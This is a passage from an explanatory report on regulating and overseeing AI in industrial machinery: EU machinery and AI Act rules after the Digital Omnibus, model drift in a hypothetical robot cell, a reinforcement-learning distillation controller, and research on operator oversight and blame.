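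Designing the danger out of the robot cell could mean adding a conveyor that carries full pallets out, so that nobody has to walk in, or using an arm too light and slow to break a bone. The old fence and gate were guards, and the camera system that replaced them is also a safeguard. The manual's sentence about poor light is a warning, and the provider relied on it for a weakness that a better safeguard, such as the brightness check, could have dealt with.

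A good design protects everyone who comes near the machine, including people who are tired, untrained or in a hurry. A fence also protects them, but only while it is in place. A warning works only if it reaches the right person and that person can act on it. If manufacturers could choose freely among the three, many would choose the warning, because it is nearly always the cheapest for them and leaves the plant to deal with the danger.

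The order puts the first duty on the maker because the best measures are available only during design. By the time a plant receives a robot, its maker has already decided how heavy the arm is and how fast it can move. For the cell as a whole, the maker is usually the integrator, which decides where the arm stands and how people get to the pallets.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), allows manufacturers to protect people from the moving parts that do a machine's work with fixed guards, gates that stop the machine when they open, protective devices that sense people, or a combination, so a fence is not required. If a component of a protective device is missing or fails, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start. Emergency stops may only back up other safeguards, not replace them, so the operator's button could not count as the cell's main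 protection.

A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, easily meets the rule about failing components. If a lamp burns out, the receiver detects the missing beam and the machine stops, as it would if somebody had walked in. The camera system can also stop the machine if a cable is unplugged. On the night of the accident, however, every component was working and the output was wrong. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count missed detections and drift as malfunctions, but they interpret the AI Act, not the Machinery Regulation. It would be sensible to read the two laws alike. But no maker can promise that a model will stop the arm whenever its output is wrong, because nothing inside the system marks the output as wrong, so something outside the model has to do it.

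Governments and engineers still disagree about how far sensors may replace barriers. A draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, would allow other solutions where physical guards are impractical. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), France objected that this appears to conflict with the Regulation. Some members replied that physical guards should not be the only acceptable solution. The group agreed only that the draft needed improvement.

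### What the plant owes its workers

The plant has its own safety duties, regardless of the maker's. The Machinery Regulation covers the design and construction of machines, and leaves the member states free to protect the people who install and use them. The national laws that protect these people implement several EU directives. Under the Framework Directive of 1989, an employer must ensure its workers' safety in every aspect of their work, and it keeps that duty even if it hires outside experts.

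The employer must avoid risks where it can, assess those that remain, tackle them at the source and prefer measures that protect everybody to measures that protect one person. Instructions to workers come last on this list of principles, as they do on the manufacturer's. The employer must also adjust its measures when circumstances change.

The Work Equipment Directive of 2009 also requires machines to suit the job and the conditions on site. A robot can therefore meet every requirement for its sale and still be unsuitable for a particular site. If a machine's safety depends on how it is installed, a competent person must inspect it before its first use. Further inspections must follow exceptional events that could make it unsafe, such as modifications and accidents.

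These rules cover most of what the biscuit plant did wrong. Turning off half the lights changed the circumstances, so the plant should have revised its risk assessment. The overnight update was arguably a modification that called for an inspection, but a plant cannot inspect after an update it doesn't know about. A contract that allows automatic updates should therefore at least require the provider to announce them.

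The United States has no general counterpart to the Machinery Regulation, and a company can sell an industrial robot without first showing anyone that it is safe. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 puts the duty on employers, who must keep the workplace free of "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A separate OSHA rule requires employers to guard dangerous machinery, so a plant that buys a robot without a guard has to add one. The maker follows voluntary standards and can be sued if somebody gets hurt.

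The moving arm is a hazard that everyone recognises, so an American plant has to keep people away from it whether or not the plant understands the software. That duty applies even if the model's trouble with crouching people was not itself a recognised hazard because only the provider had the test results.

The American approach makes it clear who must act, but the employer knows the least about a trained model and gets test results only if it negotiates for them. The EU's overlapping duties suit AI better in principle, as long as the maker's duties cover the problems specific to AI. The AI Act was supposed to ensure this for machinery, but legislators changed their approach in July 2026.

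### What the Digital Omnibus did to machinery

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products under the laws in Section A, the Act's rules on high-risk AI apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under the laws in Section B, most of the Act does not apply, and the product law has to include similar requirements. Machinery used to be in Section A.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this as follows:

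1. It deleted machinery from Section A and added the Machinery Regulation to Section B.
2. As a result, only a few articles of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. They are Article 6(1), which determines what is high-risk, a new Article 60a on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or deal with transition and review.
3. It instructed the Commission to add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers the legislators have given it. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.
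4. For the time being, a maker can follow the harmonised standards written for the AI Act. Authorities will then presume that its AI meets the corresponding requirements of the Machinery Regulation.

The delegated acts must reflect Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which covers risk management, training data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security. They must also reflect Article 17 on quality management, Article 19 on keeping logs, Article 72 on monitoring a system after its sale and Article 73 on reporting serious incidents.

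The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so it may apply for about 18 months without these additions. Manufacturers will still have to meet its general safety requirements. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, say that manufacturers must assess the risks of their AI even while harmonised standards are missing. They advise manufacturers to use current technical standards for this and, to avoid liability, to take account of the state of science and technology as well.

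The Regulation also has rules specific to machine learning. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes an entry for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Makers must have these components checked by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government to assess products. Four industry associations asked for a delay of at least 24 months, arguing that nobody had settled what the entry meant. By March 2026 they had dropped the request without giving a reason. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) had opposed the delay and called the wording clear.

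It is unclear whether the wording covers the camera system, because its model was trained in the provider's laboratory and does not change between updates. But this may make little practical difference, since devices that detect people are on a second list. Their makers can certify their own products only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. According to the European Commission's minutes, they otherwise need a notified body too, and guidance on AI was still pending in April 2026.

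### The case for the change and the unions' objection

The legislators' reason was that applying both laws to one machine could mean two sets of requirements and two assessments for the same component. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by a trade association of technology companies, puts the saving for a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer at up to €600,000 in the first year. That is an upper limit from an interested party, but duplicate paperwork does cost money without making a robot safer.

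In an article for Social Europe, the ETUC illustrates its objection with a hypothetical forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the AI fails to recognise him, and the driver slams on the brakes just in time. Afterwards no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself was at fault. The ETUC wants a guarantee that the new machinery rules will require such records and everything else the AI Act would have required. It argues that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

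The unions also say, correctly, that the AI Act already had ways of preventing duplication. The preamble to the Omnibus lists these provisions, which allow a company to include AI risks in the risk and quality management it already does for its product. The legislators could have tried these provisions before moving machinery.

The complaint about waiting until August 2028 is weaker. The Omnibus also postponed the rules for AI in products that stayed in Section A, such as lifts, from August 2027 to August 2028. The rules for AI in machinery would have been delayed just as long if machinery had stayed in Section A.

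The bigger problem is that on that date the rules for AI in lifts will start automatically, whereas the rules for AI in machines will start only if the Commission has written them in delegated acts. Parliament and the Council can each block such an act within two months, or four if they extend the period, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out. The Omnibus contains no fallback if the acts are late. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a commentary from a French organisation that specialises in occupational risks, concludes that the legislators aimed to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

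### Which AI counts as a safety component

The delegated acts will cover only AI that is high-risk under the AI Act. For a part of a machine, this depends on whether it is a safety component. A part qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The Omnibus kept both alternatives but specified that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or mitigate such risks.

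Recital 7 of the Omnibus, part of its explanatory preamble, lists the kinds of AI that have no safety function. These are systems intended solely to assist users, optimise performance, make a service more efficient, automate tasks, add convenience or control quality in matters unrelated to safety. One example is a camera that picks out broken biscuits.

But a provider cannot escape the rules just by calling its product an optimiser. AI can be a safety component either because it has a safety function or because its failure would be dangerous, and the recital narrows only the first of these tests. The European Commission's draft guidelines, which appeared two months before the Omnibus and contain much the same list, illustrate the second with AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. This AI has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if its failure could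 cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide, rather than merely raise the heating bill.

The draft also mentions a vision system that detects people and makes a robot slow down or stop, almost identical to the one in the robot cell. It counts as a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. The forklift brake should count for the same reason, so the ETUC's fear that a narrower definition could exclude it seems unfounded under the current text. Even if the maker advertised the brake as driver assistance, its failure could endanger people.

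AI is harder to classify when its danger depends on the rest of the machine. Suppose a supplier sells software that plans faster paths for robot arms. A badly planned path breaks a few boxes if the robot is behind a fence, but could break someone's arm in an open cell. The supplier may not know which kind of cell its customer has, so it should either find out or state in its instructions that the software is only for fenced cells.

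### The missing duties of the user

Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the duties of companies that use high-risk AI. It is neither among the articles that still apply directly to AI in machines nor among the provisions that the delegated acts must reflect. On a plain reading of the text, a plant that runs an AI safety component in a machine will therefore have no duties as a user under either law.

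This is an interpretation, and no court has ruled on it. Legal commentators have paid the question little attention. Ahmadi and Haas describe the consequences for manufacturers, as does EUROGIP. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says that "the protection is not dropped, it is relocated" and lists the provisions to be carried over, but does not mention that the user's duties are missing. The comment is fair for the maker's duties but, on this reading, wrong for the user's.

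The omission may be deliberate. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation sets requirements for how manufacturers design and build machines, and a rule that a factory must assign competent staff would fit badly there. But the legislators' argument about overlap does not justify the omission, because the Machinery Regulation contains no comparable user duties for Article 26 to duplicate. Workplace law is a better justification, since it already covers many of the same duties.

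| Duty of the user under Article 26 | What EU workplace law requires of the plant anyway |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | Provide equipment that suits the job and the site, and maintain it |
| Assign competent people to oversee the system | Train the workers who use the equipment |
| Monitor the system, stop using it if it seems dangerous and tell the provider | Inspect it after exceptional events and protect workers, but no general duty to tell the provider |
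| Report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities | Report accidents at work to the national authorities |
| Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Nothing specific |
| Inform workers and their representatives before using the system | Consult them about new technology and inform them about risks |

The plant still has to protect its own workers, but it loses most of its duties towards the provider. Even if the delegated acts require the provider to monitor its systems after their sale and report serious incidents, the provider can report only what it hears about. The plant will have no clear obligation under EU safety law to pass on a log entry about an arm that did not slow down, and it will not have to keep the images.

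The Commission could fix some of this without Article 26 by requiring makers to state in their instructions what the user must monitor and report. A plant that ignored such instructions would struggle to argue that it had provided suitable equipment. Member states could also put the missing duties into their workplace laws. Until either happens, the provider has to secure those duties by contract.

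### AI in utilities and in managing workers

The transfer of machinery did not affect the high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act, for which both providers and users will have duties from 2 December 2027. The law firm Arthur Cox lists critical infrastructure and employment among these uses. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the infrastructure category covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The waterworks with the AI-controlled chlorine valve will therefore have to comply with Article 26 in full.

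The employment category includes AI that assigns tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, and AI that monitors and evaluates their performance. If the biscuit plant buys such a program to decide who works at which station, it will have to oversee the program, keep its logs and inform the workforce. The plant will have no duties under Article 26 for the cameras that are supposed to stop the robot from hitting workers.

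The history of the two areas can explain this difference. Factories had detailed safety laws long before AI, whereas few laws dealt with software that ranks employees. But the difference is hard to justify by the amount of danger involved. A waterworks and a biscuit plant may each rely on a trained model to prevent an injury, and in both cases the model can get worse without anyone noticing.

### Drift in the robot cell

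Suppose people come near the robot 200 times a day and go into the cell on about 20 of those occasions. In the conditions the provider tested, the system misses one approach in 10,000. After the plant changes its lighting, it misses one in 500.

| | Tested conditions | After the lighting change |
|---|---|---|
| Expected misses per day | 200 ÷ 10,000 = 0.02 | 200 ÷ 500 = 0.4 |
| One miss every | 50 days | 2.5 days |
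| Expected misses in 60 days | 1.2 | 24 |

Misses have become 20 times as common, yet the cell looks the same as before. The panel shows no fault, and most of the people missed are just walking past, out of the arm's reach. The line may run slightly faster, because the arm slows down less often.

The miss rate at night is much higher than the average. If 50 of the 200 daily approaches take place at night and the daytime rate has not changed, the day shift accounts for only 0.015 of the 0.4 daily misses. The other 0.385 occur in the 50 night approaches, a rate of about one miss in 130 approaches. Repeating the integrator's walking test during the day would have shown nothing unusual.

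Repeating it at night might not have helped either. At a miss rate of one in 130, a test of 20 walks has only about a 14% chance of including a miss, and it would take roughly 390 walks to raise that chance to 95%. A short walking test can reveal a blind corner or a disconnected camera, but it is a poor way to measure a small error rate.

The plant was in the best position to notice because it had the complaint in the shift log. Suppose workers notice and write down one miss in ten. In the tested conditions, the plant should expect a complaint about every 500 days, so the chance of at least one in any 60 days is about 11%. After the lighting change, it should expect one every 25 days, and the chance rises to about 91%. So a single complaint soon after the lighting change was good evidence that something was wrong. To see this, the supervisor needed to know only that such complaints should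 be very rare.

The provider could have noticed too if the edge computer had sent it a daily summary of image brightness. A sudden drop every night at ten o'clock would have been obvious, and the summary would have revealed nothing about the plant's workers or products. Article 72 requires this kind of monitoring after sale, so the delegated acts should eventually make it compulsory for machines. The integrator had finished its work and had no reason to come back.

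### Adding a light curtain

None of these people could have noticed a particular miss in time to stop the arm, so the cell needs a safeguard that works even when the model's output is wrong.

Suppose the plant installs a light curtain around the area the arm can reach, far enough out for the arm to slow down before anyone gets to it. Whenever someone breaks a beam, the robot's controller slows the arm, whatever the model outputs. The arm stays slow until the person has left and pressed a reset button outside the cell. The button is necessary because a curtain detects people crossing it but not people already inside.

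With this curtain, the worker would probably not have been seriously hurt, even if the model had missed her the whole time she was there. She would have broken a beam on her way in, regardless of the lights, her jacket or the pallet in front of her, and the arm would still have been slow when she crouched in the corner.

The curtain also makes drift easier to measure. Each time somebody crosses it while the output is "no person", the edge computer can record a miss. With 20 entries a day, a miss rate of one in 10,000 would produce one record every 500 days, and a rate of one in 500 one every 25 days. After three months in the new lighting, the plant could expect three or four records when it should have had none.

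A serious injury would now require both the curtain and the cameras to fail during the same visit. Multiplying their failure rates gives a tiny number, but this is valid only if the failures are independent. This kind of calculation also leaves out some of the curtain's weaknesses. Plants usually switch a curtain off briefly to let a pallet through, and a person can slip in behind the pallet. Workers who find the reset button tiresome may also look for a way around it.

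The curtain may make the AI unnecessary. The plant bought the cameras to avoid stopping the robot at every pallet change, and a curtain that slows the arm achieves much the same thing without a trained model. The cameras are still useful as a second layer of protection because they can detect a person who got past the curtain, but the plant might reasonably decide that this isn't worth the price.

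### An AI-controlled distillation column

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has a distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant that separates butadiene from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Automatic control worked well for most of the process, but operators had to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the company deliberately looked early on for a task that AI could do and its existing equipment could not, and left alone the controls that already worked.

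Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of industrial control systems, provided the AI. The AI used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for the results. It practised on a simulation of the column, so its early mistakes did no damage. It needed only about 30 learning trials, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article by a Yokogawa vice president.

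The two companies divided the work in writing, and Yokogawa (2022) lists the tasks of each. The plant, then owned by JSR, provided its process data, evaluated the safety of the AI and worked out which safety systems it would need. Yokogawa built and maintained the AI, and both companies worked on connecting it to the control system. The plant's own technical team also checked that the AI interacted correctly with the safety and alarm systems, so the supplier did not make the final judgement on whether its own product was safe.

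Engineers first tested the AI by comparing its decisions with past and live data from the column. For six months, operators then reviewed each valve setting it recommended and manually entered the ones they accepted. After these checks, the AI controlled the valves directly for 35 days from 17 January 2022. Nobody had to take over during those 840 hours, and all of the product met the specifications.

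The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI handled outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year and used 40% less steam than manual control. The plant formally adopted it in March 2023. According to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, by 2026 the AI had run for more than four years without problems attributable to the model.

Several safeguards remained outside the AI. Fixed rules limited the settings it could choose. The plant kept its existing alarms, emergency shutoff and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions are met. Operators could turn the AI off and return to normal control. Sakura told a conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days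 to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

All of this evidence comes from the two companies, or from trade magazines that published a Yokogawa executive's article or were sponsored by Yokogawa. The accounts also leave some doubt about drift. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. Yokogawa's later account of the project says a new, more stable version started in April 2022, also after a shutdown. Both can be true if they refer to different shutdowns, but the model looks more robust in the announcement alone than in the two accounts together.

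Even a perfect record would not show that the AI could safely run without the other safeguards. When a system has run without a failure, a common statistical rule divides the running time by three to estimate, with 95% confidence, the shortest average time between failures. After 840 hours without a failure, the system could still fail as often as once every 280 hours. Four years without a failure, or about 35,000 hours, would still allow one about every 16 months. That rate would be excellent for a program that saves steam but unacceptable for the only safeguard against an explosion.

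In the EU, the interlocks could also affect how the law classifies such a system. The AI at Yokkaichi saves energy and keeps the product within its specifications, so under recital 7 it has no safety function. With independent interlocks and an emergency shutoff, a failure of the AI would probably waste steam or spoil some butadiene without endangering anyone. If so, the AI would not be a safety component. If the plant removed those safeguards, the same software could become a safety component.

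## Human oversight and the blame of operators

At Yokkaichi, operators could turn the AI off and run the distillation column by hand. The operator at the biscuit plant had a stop button for each cell, but the panel showed no fault. Both companies could truthfully say that a person was overseeing the AI, even though the biscuit plant's operator had almost no chance of correcting the AI's mistake.

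### Why plants get the job

The argument for giving oversight to the user is that the plant's staff are on site, know the process and can stop the machine. A provider with hundreds of customers cannot post somebody at every plant. The AI Act therefore requires users of high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee the AI, although this duty, in Article 26, probably won't cover AI in machines.

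Knowing the process is an advantage. *Process industry disrupted*, by Vegter, Blok and Wesselink, studies a chemical plant and a pharmaceutical plant. Engineers there treated the plant as a technical system that they kept altering, whereas operators had a "rather symbiotic relationship" with the production process. Someone who has run the same line for ten years may hear that a pump is failing before any alarm goes off.

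The people who develop an AI tool also decide, often without discussing it, what operators will have left to do. Vegter and colleagues warn that these tools could let engineers rewrite the operators' work. They conclude that the problem to worry about is poor development of AI rather than poor use of it. If the developers have left the operator no useful way to intervene, appointing a more competent operator will not help.

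### What an operator needs

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2022) defines the ability to take control as having the competence, the skill and the opportunity, which includes enough time. In a plant, it is useful to divide this ability into five conditions.

| Condition | What it means | What has to come from the provider | What has to come from the plant |
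|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough between the first warning and the harm to notice, decide and act | Early warnings, or a system that slows down while it waits for a person | Enough staff that nobody watches too many machines |
| Information | Signs that an output may be wrong | Error rates, known weak spots and a signal when conditions differ from those tested | News of changes on site and of complaints from other shifts |
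| Skill | Being able to judge the AI and to work without it | Examples of typical failures to train on | Paid time for training and manual practice |
| Authority | Permission to stop the machine | Nothing, except a control that works | A rule that nobody gets into trouble for a needless stop |
| A workable alternative | Another way to run the process, or a safe way to halt it | A mode that does not rely on the AI | The people and equipment to use it |

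The integrator can supply some of the provider's share, for example by adding a separate sensor. But only the provider can change the model's design and knows how it behaved in testing, so a plant can't make up for a missing error rate by training its operators.

An operator needs all five, because having more of one does not make up for lacking another. At Buncefield, the supervisors had experience and a control room full of instruments. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the displays there overlapped, which made some critical alarms hard to identify. The gauge had also stuck on the night of the explosion, so the supervisors' experience could not have produced the missing alarm.

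Operators who can switch off an AI may be unsure whether they have the authority to do so. The operators at Yokkaichi had a way to switch it off, but they phoned to ask first. A plant that wants people to use the stop button has to tell them in advance when they may, and accept that some stops will turn out to have been unnecessary.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why overseeing a machine can be harder than doing its work. Engineers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the jobs they do not know how to automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

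People are bad at monitoring a process when very little happens, and their attention fades within about half an hour. They also find it difficult to take over, because skills fade without practice. An operator who has supervised a good system for five years may have forgotten how to manage without it, and will have to take over just when the process is behaving abnormally and demands more skill than usual. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, even if a plant bought them to save on staff.

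Later researchers describe much the same trade-off. Mancuso (2025) writes that high levels of automation reduce workload but risk disengaging operators, while low levels keep them aware of the situation but demand more of them. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* likewise links greater automation to less mental work and a weaker ability to respond quickly and accurately to unusual situations.

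Bainbridge also saw a problem with checking a computer that makes better decisions than the person checking it. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 99% of them right, while an operator working alone would get 95% right. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree 590 times, with the AI right in 495 cases and the operator in 95. An operator who never overrides the AI prevents none of its 100 mistakes, while one who overrides it at every disagreement raises the total to 500.

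Most operators in this position would learn to defer to the AI, and they would usually be right to. They can improve on its output only if they have a way to know which disagreements suggest that it may be wrong, such as a brightness check on camera images. The provider therefore has to build part of the oversight into the system.

### The moral crumple zone

People may still blame an operator for failing at an impossible task. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest to the accident takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

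One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A relief valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was closed and cut back the emergency cooling, which made the accident much worse. Cutting back the cooling was a serious mistake, but the panel's designers had made it an easy one to make.

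A finding of "operator error" is also convenient for every company involved. The provider does not have to change its product, the integrator does not have to revisit its installation, and the plant can retrain or dismiss one person and carry on.

An article published by AIhub argues that Elish's idea is incomplete. The people near the machine absorb blame after a failure, but they also continually make small corrections that prevent failures, and others credit the AI with the resulting reliability. This can happen without AI too. The gauge at Buncefield looked more dependable on paper than it was because supervisors did not record every time it stuck. To know how good its AI is, a plant has to count the corrections its staff make.

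### Careless operators

Still, some operators are careless. If the man at the biscuit plant's panel had been watching football on his phone, his colleagues could reasonably blame him for neglecting the cells, even if he could not have prevented this accident. Holding him responsible also gives him one more reason to pay attention.

People seem to take conduct into account when they assign blame. *Who's to Blame*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants in which a person and a machine, acting independently, contributed to the same harm. Blame depended on which of them had broken a norm, rather than on which was human.

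Carelessness is harder to distinguish from the effects of automation. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* found that distraction made up 28.7% of the contributing factors in reported crashes of partly automated vehicles, compared with 9.8% in those of other vehicles. The automation may make drivers inattentive, as Bainbridge would predict, or inattentive people may buy such cars. Reporters may also ask about distraction more often when a car was steering itself.

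In July 1984, a die-cast operator died after a robot pinned him against a post, the first publicly documented robot death in the United States. He had 15 years' experience, and the plant considered him among the most adept at working with its two robots. He had also been formally trained not to enter the robot's area while it was running, so his own behaviour may have been the main cause. But if one of the plant's most capable workers can make this mistake, telling the others to be careful is unlikely to be enough.

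The argument from carelessness justifies holding operators responsible for what they can control, such as staying at the panel, leaving safeguards switched on and reporting faults, but not blaming them for reacting too slowly when nobody could have reacted in time, because more care would not have helped. Such blame can even make a plant less safe. An operator who expects to be blamed after every near miss may stop writing in the shift log, which at the biscuit plant contained the clearest warning anyone had.

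### Experiments in a simulated control room

The most relevant experiments on operators took place in a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. Amazu and colleagues divided 92 people equally into four groups. Each group dealt with three emergencies, the last of which set off a flood of alarms. The first group had paper instructions and a plain list of alarms. The second had paper instructions and alarms coloured by urgency. The third had coloured alarms and on-screen instructions, and the fourth had the same plus an AI system that diagnosed faults and recommended actions.

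Participants rated the support they received on a scale from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent). The table gives average ratings for the first and last emergency.

| Group | Alarm priorities, first | Alarm priorities, last | Instructions, first | Instructions, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, plain alarms | 2.81 | 2.19 | 4.14 | 3.62 |
| Paper, coloured alarms | 4.38 | 4.14 | 4.33 | 3.48 |
| Screen, coloured alarms | 4.27 | 3.68 | 4.23 | 3.32 |
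| Screen, coloured alarms, AI | 4.43 | 3.62 | 4.26 | 3.10 |

Colouring the alarms made a clear difference, but the researchers could not distinguish the effect of adding AI from chance. In the second emergency, people with paper instructions and coloured alarms rated their instructions significantly higher than the AI group did. But some people in the AI group did not use the written instructions because they had the AI, so the group's ratings are weak evidence about the AI itself.

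Participants' performance is more informative than their reports of feeling supported. Another analysis from the same project compared 25 people who had the AI with 23 who did not. The AI group reacted faster in the first two emergencies, but reaction times did not differ significantly in the third. The researchers also interrupted participants to ask what the plant was doing and what would happen next. The AI group did worse on these questions, although the two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their own awareness. If this result is right, operators can lose track of a process without noticing.

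That conclusion may not be right. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes what looks like nearly the same comparison, with 47 people, and reports that awareness increased. The two analyses use such similar data and reach opposite conclusions, so they are a poor basis for claiming either.

These experiments also did not test whether people notice when an AI's advice is wrong, which is an overseer's main job and the hardest part of oversight. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommendations as ideal and counted departures from them as errors, which is a reasonable way to find out whether advice helps. Each emergency lasted only 15 to 18 minutes, too short for the boredom that worried Bainbridge. Most participants were master's students, with an average age of 25 according to *Managing the unexpected* (2025),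 another article on the experiment. They had not lost manual skills through years of relying on automation.

The AI system combined a learned model, which proposed an exact valve setting, with a second model based largely on physical equations, which gave a safe range. If the proposed setting fell outside the range, the operator saw only the range. This feature is worth copying because it gives operators a check that does not depend on their spotting the learned model's mistakes unaided.

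Control rooms are already adopting AI without waiting for better evidence. TenneT, which runs high-voltage electricity grids in the Netherlands and Germany, has introduced an AI tool called GridOptions to support its operators' decisions, according to *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* (Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster).

Research on wrong outputs comes mostly from other fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites work finding that experienced programmers who oversee AI agents tend to save time by assuming that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Plant operators might take similar shortcuts, such as assuming that a cell is safe if its panel shows no warnings, but the programmers' behaviour doesn't prove that they do.

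### Whom people blame

Elish's cases show that operators can get too much blame, but a few famous accidents cannot show how common this is. Psychologists have studied the question by describing accidents and asking people who was at fault. Only some of these experiments involve workplaces.

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, wrote 24 accident stories, including one in which a metal rod pierces a car plant worker's shoulder while he is repairing a conveyor belt. In half the versions, an "autonomous robot" was moving the rod, and in the others, a "machine" was, with no other difference. The 145 participants blamed the robot slightly more than the machine, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. They blamed the manager in charge of safety about equally in both versions.

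NC State's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?* describes an experiment in which 164 people divided the blame for workplace failures among a human, a robot and the surroundings. A robot presented as non-autonomous got almost as little blame as the surroundings, while an autonomous one got almost as much as the human. The university's press text says that participants "usually blamed the robot" in the autonomous cases, but this goes further than the researchers' own summary, in which humans still got the most blame overall.

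These results suggest that a label can affect how much people blame an operator. A company that advertises its robot as autonomous and then calls the operator the "responsible supervisor" after an accident is trying to benefit from two conflicting descriptions. But neither experiment included questions about the robot's maker, so they cannot show how people would divide blame between a worker and a provider.

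The best evidence for that comparison comes from driving. Beckers and colleagues told 250 people about a partly automated car that suddenly asked its driver to take over. The driver failed to do so and crashed. In different versions, the driver was attentive, had chosen to look at a screen, or had let their mind wander. Participants understood that distraction made the driver less able to prevent the crash, but did not blame the driver any less for it. On a 100-point scale, they blamed the driver about 65 points more than the car and 56 points more than its manufacturer. They treated the manufacturer no differently even when the driver's lapse was unintentional.

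This is close to what Elish predicts, but it may not fully apply to a factory. A driver usually chooses to buy the car and switch on the automation, whereas an operator watches whatever the employer has installed, so people might judge the operator less harshly.

Results from other fields are less consistent. In a medical survey reported in *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, 63.4% of respondents blamed the manufacturer when a robot carrying out a surgeon's plan malfunctioned. When the robot made most of the decisions itself, 39.5% blamed the surgeon, 25.1% the manufacturer and 21.3% the hospital. A clear technical fault apparently leads people to blame the manufacturer. This is a disadvantage for operators of AI, because a model can give a wrong output while every component works normally.

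*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four experiments on lending with a total of 1,801 participants. Participants held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI rather than another person. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations while an AI system limited them to six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Even people with only one option did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible than people with six did.

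*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that adding a developer to the story reduced the blame that participants gave the human user but hardly changed their view of the AI. The setting was not industrial, but the finding may also apply to accident reports. Readers will probably blame the person next to a machine more if the report doesn't also describe the companies that designed and installed the machine.

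### What the security agencies ask of plants and vendors

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is meant to keep people in control of industrial AI. It advises plant owners to consider first whether an established technology would meet their needs. If they choose AI, the guidance recommends limiting the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is "in the loop" (takes part in the decision).

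The agencies also want plants to maintain their staff's manual skills and train them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. Plants should decide in advance how poor an AI system's results may get before control returns to conventional automation or to people. Their safety procedures and emergency plans should cover AI failures and ways to bypass or replace the AI.

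CISA asks vendors for details of the AI features in their products and where the models run. A vendor that finds signs its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action should tell its customers. Customers should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, and agree with the vendor on when AI features can be switched off, "with control given to the operator".

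That phrase is ambiguous, since the guidance often uses "operator" for the company that runs a plant. A contract could give the company an off switch that only a manager may use, which would be of little help to the person on the night shift. The company has to give that person the authority to use it too.

The agencies' requests to vendors are well suited to what only a provider can supply, but the agencies cannot enforce them here and mostly tell plants what to demand. A large utility may get what it asks for, but a biscuit maker buying one camera system may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

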